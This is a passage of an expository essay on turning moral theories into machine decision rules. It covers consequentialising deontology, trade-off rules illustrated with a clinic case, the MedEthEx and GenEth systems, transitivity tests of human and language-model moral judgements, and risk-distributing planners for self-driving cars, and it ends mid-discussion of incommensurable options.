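Some philosophers argue that every plausible moral theory, even a deontological one, has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts. Constructing that counterpart is called *consequentialising* the theory. For example, one could consequentialise a ban on lying by ranking every outcome in which the agent lies below every outcome in which the agent doesn't.

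Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, state precisely when this is possible. Let $[K]$ be the options available in a context $K$, and let $R(K)$ be the options the theory permits there. The theory can be consequentialised if there is a transitive relation $\succeq$, under which every option also ranks at least level with itself, such that in every context

$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : x \succeq y \text{ for all } y \in [K]\}.$$

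In other words, the permissible options are always the highest-ranked ones available.

Some sensible rules don't fit this formula. Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who politely avoids taking the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the medium piece is the biggest, so the guest may take only the small one. The first verdict requires the medium and small pieces to rank equally, and the second requires the small piece to rank higher.

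The contradiction disappears if the ranking treats taking the medium piece when it is the biggest and taking it when a bigger piece is available as different options. But a modeller who builds the whole context into each option can represent *any* set of verdicts this way, since no option ever appears in two contexts. Such a ranking only restates the verdicts, so it can't guide anyone in a new situation.

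Dietrich and List propose representing a theory by specifying which properties matter in a context and which sets of properties outweigh which others. For the cake, the only relevant property is being the biggest piece on offer, and lacking it outweighs having it. This gives the right verdict in both cases and explains it, whereas a bare ranking only shows the guest that the small piece is better.

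Their method also covers satisficing utilitarianism, which permits any option whose total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. Suppose three options have totals of 100, 85 and 70. In pairwise choices, the theory permits both 100 and 85, and both 85 and 70, but it forbids 70 when 100 is available. No transitive ranking can match these verdicts, because if 100 ties with 85 and 85 ties with 70, then 100 must tie with 70. The theory also needs a ratio scale. If we subtract 50 from every total, the first two options have 50 and 35, and the second is no longer permissible because 35 is less than 0.8 times 50.

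Representing theories by reasons doesn't fully avoid triviality. Dietrich and List acknowledge that if every logically possible property is admissible, their method can represent every possible set of verdicts, because "being this option in this context" would count as a reason. They respond by restricting the admissible properties, which requires a view about what could matter morally.

Critics also object to consequentialising where it succeeds. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* discusses Robert Nozick's complaint that a similar strategy was "gimmicky" and Hurley's objection that the ranking can be an "explanatory fifth wheel". Hurley's point is that a ranking built by copying a deontologist's verdicts doesn't explain them. Douglas Portmore suggests avoiding the copying by bringing judgements about right acts and judgements about the ranking into reflective equilibrium, so that the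 ranking could help explain the verdicts. For a model builder, the objection matters most when the program has to handle a case that nobody has judged yet. A list of copied verdicts doesn't cover such a case, but a stated reason such as "it would be a lie" may still apply.

### Prohibitions as large negative numbers

Programmers often represent a prohibition as a large penalty. Suppose a program counts each life saved as 1 and each killing as −1,000. As long as no case involves more than 1,000 lives and the program can always avoid killing, its verdicts match an absolute prohibition. If a killing would save 1,001 people, the program chooses the killing. A larger penalty only raises the threshold, although that may be good enough for a program that handles cases involving few people.

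The builder must also decide which killings incur the penalty. If all of them do, the program will kill one person to stop someone else from murdering two, since −1,000 is better than −2,000. Most people who believe in a prohibition on killing reject this. If only the program's own killings count, it will still kill one person today to stop itself from killing two tomorrow. The builder can avoid that by counting only the killings the program commits now, but these restrictions add information about who acts and when to what was supposed to be a description of an outcome.

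Dietrich and List can represent the difference between minimising rights violations and refusing to commit any. Under the first view, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", an option with fewer violations outweighs one with more. On their stricter alternative, only options with no violations outweigh anything. If every available option violates a right, the first view permits the one with the fewest violations and the second permits nothing. A program that adds up penalties for a finite list of options always finds a highest score, so it never reports that every option is wrong. A machine may sensibly act anyway in such a case, but its operator might want to know that the action wronged someone who is owed an apology.

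The size of the penalty for killing is mostly arbitrary. If a program counts each life saved as +1 and killing someone as −1,000, whoever chose −1,000 wanted a number larger than any likely benefit, and wasn't claiming that killing is a thousand times as bad as saving a life is good. But the size affects the program's decisions if it multiplies penalties by probabilities. A 1% risk of killing someone then counts as −10, so the program will take the risk to save 11 people. With a penalty of −1,000,000 it would refuse, although either penalty would stop it from killing someone for certain to save 11 people.

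### Do people's judgements fit a scale?

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh lives consistently. The 1,745 participants read about a war that country A is certain to win against country B. A can fight B's army or bomb B's civilians to make B surrender sooner. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers die if there is no bombing, 4 million civilians die if A relies on bombing alone, and intermediate strategies kill some of each. Participants chose the outcome that felt morally right in 21 such scenarios with different numbers. They did this once with civilians who had opposed the war and soldiers who were conscripts, and again in a version where either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

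The test of consistency was the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which comes from economics. Roughly, a person violates it if some of their choices imply that one outcome is more right than a second, while others imply that the second is at least as right as the first. In each version, 71% to 78% of participants never violated it. Simulated participants who chose at random had a median of 61 violations. People who always choose the same extreme, such as sparing every civilian, pass automatically, but 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once. Most of these participants also had no violations in a given version.

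Guzmán and colleagues fitted a "rightness function" to the average answers:

$$v(c,s) = \alpha^{1/\sigma} c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}.$$

Here $c$ and $s$ are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive, $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians, and $\sigma$ determines how strongly the answer responds to the number of soldiers that each civilian death saves. The fitted $\sigma$ was about 2. The weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing, and with that weight the function is highest in the scenario above if A spares about 2.0 million of the 4 million civilians. The weight was 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered (about 2.9 million spared) and 0.49 when the civilians supported the war (about 1.6 million spared).

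These results are evidence that many people order the outcomes consistently, but they don't show that the values are on an interval or ratio scale. Squaring $v$ would change its values without changing any choice, so we can't infer that an outcome with twice the value is twice as right.

Researchers dispute how people arrive at such consistent compromises. The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes judgements in these dilemmas to a conflict between deliberate reasoning and an emotional alarm against causing harm. Guzmán and colleagues argued that an alarm whose demands are non-negotiable would rule out compromises. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) responded that the mechanism he proposes still can't produce compromises that respect the axioms of rational choice.

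The experiment also gave people an easy trade-off, since both values were numbers of lives and the format never changed. Judgements about medicine seem less stable. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that people's views of which treatment is more ethical reversed depending on whether they compared treatments side by side or rated each one separately. Numerical information had more influence on the comparisons, and qualitative information had more influence on the separate ratings. If people construct some moral judgements on the spot, as this study suggests, a model fitted to ratings may mispredict their comparisons.

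### People who answer differently each time

People also answer the same question differently on different occasions, which makes transitivity hard to test. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine an academic adviser who chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching that day, so her ranking on any given day is transitive, even though her choices taken together look like a cycle.

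One can test for such a mixture of transitive rankings. If $P_{xy}$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, any mixture must satisfy

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1.$$

The adviser's choices give $2/3 + 2/3 - 1/3 = 1$, so she passes. Someone with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 gets 1.1 and fails, even though their most frequent choices form a consistent ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled different people's choices, many from studies of gambles, and found statistically significant violations in only four, about as many as chance would produce.

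Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reach a less favourable conclusion from six replications of a well-known experiment with lotteries. Many participants' most frequent choices formed cycles, which fits a model where people compare options one feature at a time. Such cycles rule out a single fixed ranking with occasional mistakes, but the adviser shows that they don't prove anyone's preferences are intransitive at a given moment.

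In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested the moral judgements of 28 people. Everyone's answers were consistent with a mixture of transitive rankings, and also with a single ranking applied with a good deal of error. A single ranking applied with little error fitted badly. So a program that gives each person one fixed scale may predict their usual answer, but it will miss much of the variation.

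### Five language models

Wasson and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In each question, they described two wrongs and asked the model which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being. Comparing every pair of principles takes 21 questions. The researchers repeated these questions at six levels of severity and with the two wrongs in both orders, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in total. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer instead of asking each question repeatedly.

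In 36 of the 60 choice sets, the more probable answers fitted a single weak order, a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties. This is far better than chance, since only 0.24% of the possible answer patterns without ties are transitive. But only 8 sets still fitted a single ranking when every answer had to have a probability of at least 0.9, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. The human results aren't directly comparable, because researchers have to estimate people's probabilities from a limited number of answers and so treat small violations as sampling error.

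A model can rank the principles differently at different levels of severity without being inconsistent, because the wrongs themselves differ. Swapping the order of the two wrongs in a question should not affect the answers, but it changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one of Grok's sets, the violation of physical care was a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel. It ranked as the worst of the seven wrongs in the original order and as the second least bad after the swap.

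Wasson and colleagues ran all five models without extended reasoning because they couldn't extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer. It's also unclear how far the rankings reflect the principles. In every set, people had rated the physical care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation, so a model could rank care above loyalty just by tracking severity.

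When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models produced a transitive ranking, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averages can also mislead by producing a cycle when every set is transitive. Suppose the probabilities of judging $x$ worse than $y$, $y$ worse than $z$, and $x$ worse than $z$ are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a single ranking, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

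## Rules for combining conflicting values

Even with a sound scale for each value, a program needs a trade-off rule to turn conflicting scores into one verdict. Suppose a patient refuses a medicine that would probably prevent a stroke. His clinic can hide the medicine in his food (option A), send a nurse every day to persuade him (B), or give him a leaflet and accept his refusal (C). The staff score each option from 0 to 10 on two values.

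| Option | Harm prevented | Autonomy respected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: hide the medicine | 10 | 1 |
| B: send a nurse | 6 | 6 |
| C: accept the refusal | 4 | 9 |

Assume for now that a point of harm prevented is comparable with a point of autonomy.

### Five rules and one case

Let $v_i(x)$ be the score of option $x$ on value $i$. Five common trade-off rules are:

- *Weighted sum.* Choose the option with the largest $\sum_i w_i v_i(x)$, where $w_i$ is the weight on value $i$.
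- *Lexical priority.* Put the values in order. Option $x$ beats $y$ if $v_k(x) > v_k(y)$ on the first value $k$ where they differ.
- *Constraint.* Exclude every option with $v_2(x) < c$, then choose the remaining option with the largest $v_1(x)$.
- *Maximin.* Choose the option with the largest $\min_i v_i(x)$, so that its worst score is as good as possible.
- *Pareto filtering.* Remove $x$ if some $y$ has $v_i(y) \ge v_i(x)$ on every value and $v_i(y) > v_i(x)$ on at least one.

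The clinic's decision depends on which rule it programs.

| Rule | Calculation for A, B, C | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, both weights 1 | 11, 12, 13 | C |
| Lexical priority to harm | 10, 6, 4 | A |
| Autonomy at least 5, then most harm prevented | excluded, 6, 4 | B |
| Maximin | 1, 6, 4 | B |
| Pareto filtering | No option beats another on both values | A, B and C |

Most of these rules require a further choice. If the clinic uses a constraint, it has to set the threshold. A threshold on autonomy above 1 and up to 6 selects B, while one above 6 and up to 9 selects C. If the threshold is above 9, no option qualifies, and the program needs a second rule.

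Lexical priority needs only the order of the scores, but it ignores trade-offs that most people would accept. If B scored 9.9 on harm and 10 on autonomy, a rule that puts harm first would still select A.

Maximin doesn't need weights, but it does need harm and autonomy to be on one scale, just as it does with different people's welfare. If the staff divide all the autonomy scores by 3, maximin selects C. Maximin can also tie two options when one is plainly better. An option D with scores of 6 and 9 has the same worst score as B, even though it prevents as much harm and respects autonomy more. The constraint in the table ties them too. Running the Pareto filter first avoids this mistake by removing B.

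Pareto filtering relies on the fewest assumptions because it never compares harm with autonomy. For the same reason, it often leaves several options, and someone still has to choose among them.

### Why no weights select the compromise

One might expect a weighted sum to select B if the weights are right, but none do. Let $w$ be the weight on harm and $1-w$ the weight on autonomy. The totals are

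$$A = 1 + 9w, \qquad B = 6, \qquad C = 9 - 5w.$$

B beats A only if $w < 5/9$ and beats C only if $w > 3/5$, so no weight makes B the winner. C wins if $w$ is below 4/7 and A wins if it is above, so raising the weight on harm from 0.57 to 0.58 changes the clinic's choice directly from accepting the refusal to hiding the medicine.

This is because choosing A a third of the time and C two thirds of the time would give average scores of 6 for harm and 6.33 for autonomy, which is better than B. A weighted sum gives this mixture the average of its scores for A and C, so at least one of them must score higher than B. But the clinic treats each patient once and might reasonably not care about averages. Someone who chooses B because it does fairly well on both values isn't making an arithmetical mistake.

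The result also depends on the scale, as it did with the codes for low, medium and high. If the program adds weighted logarithms of the scores, B wins for any weight on harm between 0.5 and about 0.78. A program limited to weighted sums of the raw scores can never prefer B, so fitting its weights to people's judgements cannot make it represent somebody who does.

### Ross's refusal to rank duties

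Ross's seven prima facie duties are keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, acting justly, doing good, improving oneself and not harming others. He thought the duty not to harm people is generally stricter than the duty to do good, but he denied that any general rule could settle every conflict between duties.

An example like his shows why he wouldn't accept lexical priority. Most people think you should break a promise to meet a friend if you can help accident victims on the way, but not just to do slightly more good elsewhere. If keeping promises always came first, you would have to drive past the accident, and if doing good always came first, you would have to break the promise even for the slight gain. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* makes the same point about clinical ethics, where autonomy sometimes outweighs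 other considerations but sometimes doesn't, for instance when the patient's capacity is diminished.

A weighted sum can give both verdicts about the promise, because the cases differ in how much good is at stake. But it needs a weight for promises relative to benefits, whereas Ross thought people had to judge the particular case. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that relying on such judgment lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. They want to keep Ross's duties and add a procedure for resolving conflicts between them.

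Ross could answer that his theory isn't missing a rule for resolving conflicts, because no such rule exists. A procedure that settled every conflict would contradict that answer, but one that only summarises good judgements about a narrow type of case might not. Anderson and colleagues built something closer to the second kind.

### MedEthEx

The program MedEthEx handles one dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are to prevent harm, improve the patient's quality of life (benefit), and respect the patient's autonomy.

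An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, meaning informed and free of pressures such as depression or false beliefs, and +1 if it isn't. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them.

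| Patient's refusal | Try again (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Accept | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-held religious grounds | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept |
| Refuses relief from virus symptoms because of untrue rumours | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would add months, convinced he has no cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again |
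| Refuses simple surgery on a facial growth, apparently from depression | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again |

The program uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The negative examples here are the same four cases with the two actions swapped. If $\Delta h$, $\Delta b$ and $\Delta a$ are the first action's scores for harm, benefit and autonomy minus the second's, the program learned to prefer the first action if at least one of these clauses holds:

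- $\Delta a \ge 3$
- $\Delta h \ge -1$, $\Delta b \ge -3$ and $\Delta a \ge -1$
- $\Delta h \ge 1$ and $\Delta a \ge -2$
- $\Delta b \ge 3$ and $\Delta a \ge -2$

Under this rule, the health worker should challenge the refusal if it both isn't fully autonomous and would, if accepted, lead to either any preventable harm or a severe loss of benefit. In all 18 cases, the rule gives the answer Anderson and colleagues consider correct.

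They argue that a weighted sum couldn't do this, and given their scores, they are right. No positive weights fit both the antibiotic case and the chemotherapy case. The antibiotic case requires three times the weight on autonomy to exceed four times the combined weight on harm and benefit, while the chemotherapy case requires the weight on autonomy to be less than that combined weight.

But a weighted sum does work if the scale changes. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +10 instead of +2, weights of 2 on harm, 1 on benefit and 1.5 on autonomy give the same answers as the learned principle in all 18 cases. This change keeps the scores in the same order. So the four cases rule out a weighted sum only on a scale where full autonomy is one step above partial autonomy.

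Anderson and colleagues also think the principle supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good, but the training cases provide little evidence for this. A rival principle that treats harm and benefit alike also fits all four cases. Under that principle, a refusal should be challenged if it isn't fully autonomous and the levels of harm and lost benefit add up to at least 2. The two principles give different answers in only one of the 18 cases, where some harm but no benefit is at stake. The program's answer there came from the learning algorithm's bias toward clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. The answer may well be right, but a different algorithm could have learned the rival principle from the same verdicts.

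### GenEth

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties and scores. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) lets the list grow. If two cases have the same scores but ethicists give them opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicists must add a relevant feature or a finer scale.

In their driving example, the program learns when a car should take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should leave him in control. The two actions differ only in whether they respect his autonomy, so the program learns a clause to prefer an action unless it does worse on autonomy. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of his lane for no reason, and the car should take over. The program then adds a clause to prefer whichever action keeps the car in its lane, and restricts the first clause to actions that do no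 worse on lane-keeping.

The other four cases are about a driver rushing a passenger to hospital, a bale of hay on the road with another vehicle close behind, speeding without an excuse, and a driver who isn't braking for a person ahead. After all six, the program prefers one action to another if at least one of these holds:

- It does better on staying in lane.
- It does better on preventing a collision.
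- It does better on preventing imminent harm to people.
- It does better on keeping to the speed limit, and no worse on imminent harm.
- It does no worse on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed or imminent harm.

Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child, and taking control would steer the car back towards the child. The first clause favours taking control and the third favours leaving the driver alone. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) defines such principles formally, and under its definition neither action is preferable if each satisfies a clause against the other. The principle therefore treats staying in lane and sparing the child as a tie. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases are few and that more would refine the principle. Adding this case would fix the problem, but only someone who had already seen the conflict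 would know to add it.

To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions from four areas to five ethicists, who agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. A majority of the ethicists agreed with it on every question. However, 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Excluding that ethicist, the rate was 95 out of 112, or 85%. The most disputed area was the one MedEthEx covers, whether to accept a patient's refusal.

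### Hooker and Kim's criticism

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim object to training a program on ethicists' intuitions. They say that an intuition isn't an argument, and experiments have found that morally irrelevant cues affect people's intuitions. They add that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else, although the research they cite is about how well ethicists behave, which is only indirect evidence about their intuitions.

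The Andersons believe that thinking long and hard about ethics produces expertise, and they hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists really disagree. Hooker and Kim respond that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reply for a car about to hit something, but a weaker one for MedEthEx, which advises a person and can report that it has no answer.

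Hooker and Kim also object to how the program scores autonomy. Suppose a company has a manager jailed on false testimony to please the media and raise its share price, and 10,000 shareholders benefit. They argue that to count this as wrong, the program has to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. It makes no sense for her autonomy to be worth more because more people would profit from violating it.

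That would be a serious problem for a program that adds up scores, but the Andersons' programs use thresholds. The first clause in MedEthEx applies whenever the difference in autonomy is at least 3, however much benefit is on the other side. A similar clause could protect the manager against any number of shareholders, but it would have to be learned from training cases where many people stand to gain, and MedEthEx had none. The small scale is a separate problem, because ethicists have to use the same few integers to represent both the number of people affected and the size of the benefit.

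Hooker and Kim's alternative first excludes any plan that the agent couldn't rationally believe would still work if everyone with the same reasons adopted it, and any plan that interferes with other people's coherent plans. The agent then chooses the remaining plan with the highest expected utility. Hooker and Kim apply this rule to a robot that must decide whether to tell a supervisor that a patient has skipped a medicine of small benefit. The Andersons say the robot shouldn't tell. Hooker and Kim find that telling wouldn't violate the patient's autonomy, because the patient may want privacy but has no plan that telling would interfere with.

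This may not avoid intuition. A patient could plan to keep the refusal from the supervisor, in which case telling the supervisor would interfere with that plan. Somebody has to decide how to write down the patient's plan, much as a Kantian has to decide how to write down a maxim.

### Sharing out risk on the road

Self-driving cars make trade-offs between people even in ordinary traffic. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a self-driving car between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist increases the risk to the cyclist, while moving towards the truck increases the risk to the car's passengers. The German commission's guidelines don't settle where the car should drive. Awad and colleagues point out that the guidelines forbid offsetting victims against one another but then say that programming a car to reduce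 the number of injuries may be justifiable.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that distributes this risk explicitly. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates each road user's risk on each one. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

$$R = p \times H, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}.$$

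$H$ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from American crash data on serious injuries. $\Delta v$ is the change in a road user's speed on impact, $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on where the impact occurs, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fitted constants. There are separate fits for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. $H$ does not depend on age or sex. Since the planner evaluates many moments along a trajectory, it uses the highest value of $p \times H$ for each road user.

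The planner first looks for trajectories that are physically possible, free of predicted collisions and below a maximum acceptable risk. Among these, it minimises a sum of costs for risk, travel time and comfort. If there are none, it considers only risk. For $N$ road users, the risk cost is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R,$$

where

- $J_B$ is the average of everyone's risk, which a utilitarian would minimise;
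- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users;
- $J_M = (\max_i H_i)^\gamma$, with $\gamma \ge 1$, is based on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
- $J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$ reduces the importance of risk to people who are responsible for it, such as a driver breaking traffic rules, with $r_i$ from 0 up to but not including 1.

(The preprint prints $J_B$ instead of $J_R$ in the last term, which would cancel the first term, but the text makes the intention clear.)

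The planner therefore combines a constraint, a kind of lexical priority for safety, and a weighted sum that includes a maximin term. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough. But combining principles has some odd effects.

Suppose the car's passenger and a cyclist face risks of 0.01 and 0.03 on one trajectory and 0.03 each on another, with the same worst possible harm. With all weights at 1, the first two terms add up to 0.04 for the first trajectory and 0.03 for the second, so the planner chooses the second. That choice triples the passenger's risk without reducing the cyclist's. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The Pareto filter would have removed the second trajectory.

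Equal weights also don't give the principles equal influence. The maximin term ignores probability, so it can be far larger than the others. Suppose one trajectory has a 0.1% chance of doing the cyclist 0.9 of harm, a second has a 50% chance of doing 0.5, and the passenger is safe on both. If responsibility is left out, the costs with $\gamma = 1$ are about 0.90 and 0.88, so the planner chooses the second trajectory. With $\gamma = 20$ they are about 0.12 and 0.38, so it chooses the first. Anyone setting the weights would therefore have to set $\gamma$ with them.

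The responsibility term has a more worrying flaw as printed. $J_B$ divides the risks by $N$, but $J_R$ doesn't. If there are two road users and one has $r = 0.6$, the first and last terms together multiply that person's risk by $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, so they reward the planner for increasing it. Geisslinger and colleagues say they chose the weight on $J_R$ to prevent this. Dividing $J_R$ by $N$ as well would prevent it.

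Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, and compared it with a selfish planner that minimises only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower than under the selfish planner, while the car's own risk was similar. But in the accidents that occurred in the simulations, the two planners did similar total harm to other road users, which they attribute partly to the small number of accidents. The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the tests left out responsibility and couldn't reveal the problem with the responsibility formula.

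Geisslinger and colleagues treated equal weights as an example and wanted society to choose the actual weights. Geisslinger later took weights from a survey, a method discussed in a later section.

### Leben's maximin rule and Keeling's objection

Derek Leben proposed in 2017 that cars facing an unavoidable collision should use maximin alone. The car estimates each person's probability of surviving each manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest:

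$$\max_{x}\ \min_{i}\ P(i \text{ survives} \mid x).$$

Leben bases this on John Rawls's idea that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing who they would be. He thinks someone who might turn out to be the cyclist would want the worst position to be as good as possible.

Geoff Keeling objected that Leben's rule gives too much weight to the worst-off person. Suppose that swerving gives one pedestrian a 0.50 chance of survival and leaves ten other people unhurt, while braking gives each of the eleven a 0.51 chance. The rule selects braking, although the expected number of deaths is about 5.4 if the car brakes and 0.5 if it swerves.

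The rule can't be defended in this case by arguing that nobody experiences more than one death, so deaths don't add up in this way. Swerving lowers the pedestrian's chance of survival by 0.01, while braking lowers each of the others' by 0.49. Someone who compares people one at a time instead of adding up their claims would probably still swerve, to prevent the larger individual loss.

The argument from Rawls also faces a well-known objection from the economist John Harsanyi. If you are equally likely to be any of the eleven people, you maximise your chance of survival by choosing the manoeuvre with the highest average chance of survival, which is swerving. Rawls rejected this use of probabilities, but he was choosing principles for society's basic institutions. He thought it unreasonable to gamble one's whole life prospects when a decent minimum was available. A car often has at least rough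 probabilities and may have no manoeuvre that guarantees anyone a decent minimum.

The maximin term in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner is a different rule, based on the worst possible harm rather than on chances of survival. It is only one term in a sum, so the other terms can outweigh it in a case like the one with eleven people, but then the answer depends on the weights.

### Planners since 2025

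Recent work pays more attention to whose view of the situation the planner uses. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) includes policymakers and society among those whose reasons matter, and notes that they may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently from the people on the road.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, focus on what other road users can know. An automated car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may predict with confidence that the manoeuvre is safe, while the other driver does not know what it is about to do. Their planner therefore estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, from the car's perspective and from the other road user's. It can minimise the first estimate (egoistic), the second (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective),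 alongside a penalty for slow progress.

They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for ignoring differences between road users in uncertainty and severity. The criticism is fair for uncertainty but not for severity. In the earlier planner, a road user's $\Delta v$ depends on the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 90 kg cyclist, the cyclist's speed changes by 94% of their relative speed and the car's by 6%, so the estimated harm to the cyclist is much greater.

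Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. The collective setting reduced the risk cost per other road user by 8% to 22% compared with the egoistic setting, and increased the car's own risk cost by 7% to 9%. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the collective car waited. Pure altruism gave the highest collective risk of the three settings, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did.

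The collective planner predictably did well on collective risk, since that is what it was minimising. The choice of perspective also affects what the numbers measure. The collective planner merged into a narrow gap when other road users could predict the car well, and slowed down and waited for a larger one when they couldn't. This is considerate driving, but it partly reduces other people's uncertainty about the car, which isn't the same as their chance of being hurt. The researchers also set the level of that uncertainty by hand, because models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. The simulated drivers again didn't react to the car.

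## Options that cannot be ranked against each other

During the Second World War, one of Jean-Paul Sartre's students had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his mother, who depended on him. Even if he had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, he might have thought that neither option was better and that they were not equally good either. A model that scores options with a weighted sum can't represent that judgment, because two totals are either equal or one is larger.

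Philosophers use "incommensurable" both for values that have no common unit and for options like the student's, where neither is better and they aren't equal. This section uses the word only in the second sense. The lack of a common unit doesn't prevent a ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains. Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, compares a society that has basic liberties and enough wealth with a richer society that lacks those liberties. If basic liberties matter more than extra wealth, we can rank the first society higher without a common unit for the two.

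Boot thinks the lack of a common unit for two values causes trouble only if neither value is clearly more important and the options differ significantly on both. In his main example, 1,000 patients have a disease and the budget covers treatment for 500. Half have a serious form and would each gain one year of healthy life, while the other half have a milder form and would each gain two. Treating the milder cases does twice as much good but leaves the patients in greater need untreated. He argues that impartial reasoning can't determine how much need should count relative to benefit.

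### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that such options exist relies on making one of them slightly better. The student's options are *fight* and *stay*, and *fight+* is a version of *fight* in which he contributes a little more to the war.

1. *Fight* is neither better nor worse than *stay*.
2. *Fight+* is better than *fight*.
3. *Fight+* is not better than *stay*.
4. If *fight* and *stay* were equally good, anything better than *fight* would also be better than *stay*.
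5. So *fight* and *stay* are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

The argument is valid, and the second and fourth premises are hard to deny. Someone who rejects the conclusion will probably say that the student has misjudged the first or third premise. Donald Regan, for instance, holds that of any two items, either one is better or they are precisely equal in value. If the student can judge the value of his options only roughly, a small improvement may not change his judgement even though one option really is better.

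Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, answers with a case where ignorance seems impossible, which Goodman (2021) retells in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. A diner has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and cares only about which tastes better to her. She finds neither tastier, and adding whipped cream improves the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet. She is the authority on what tastes good to her, so she does not seem to be missing any fact.

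This reply works fairly well for desserts, although people can be unsure even about their own pleasures. It is less convincing for the student, who has no special authority over what he morally ought to do. He could still be ignorant of how his options compare, even if the diner is not.

### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Joseph Raz thinks options like these are incomparable. In his example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and there is no undiscovered fact about which is better.

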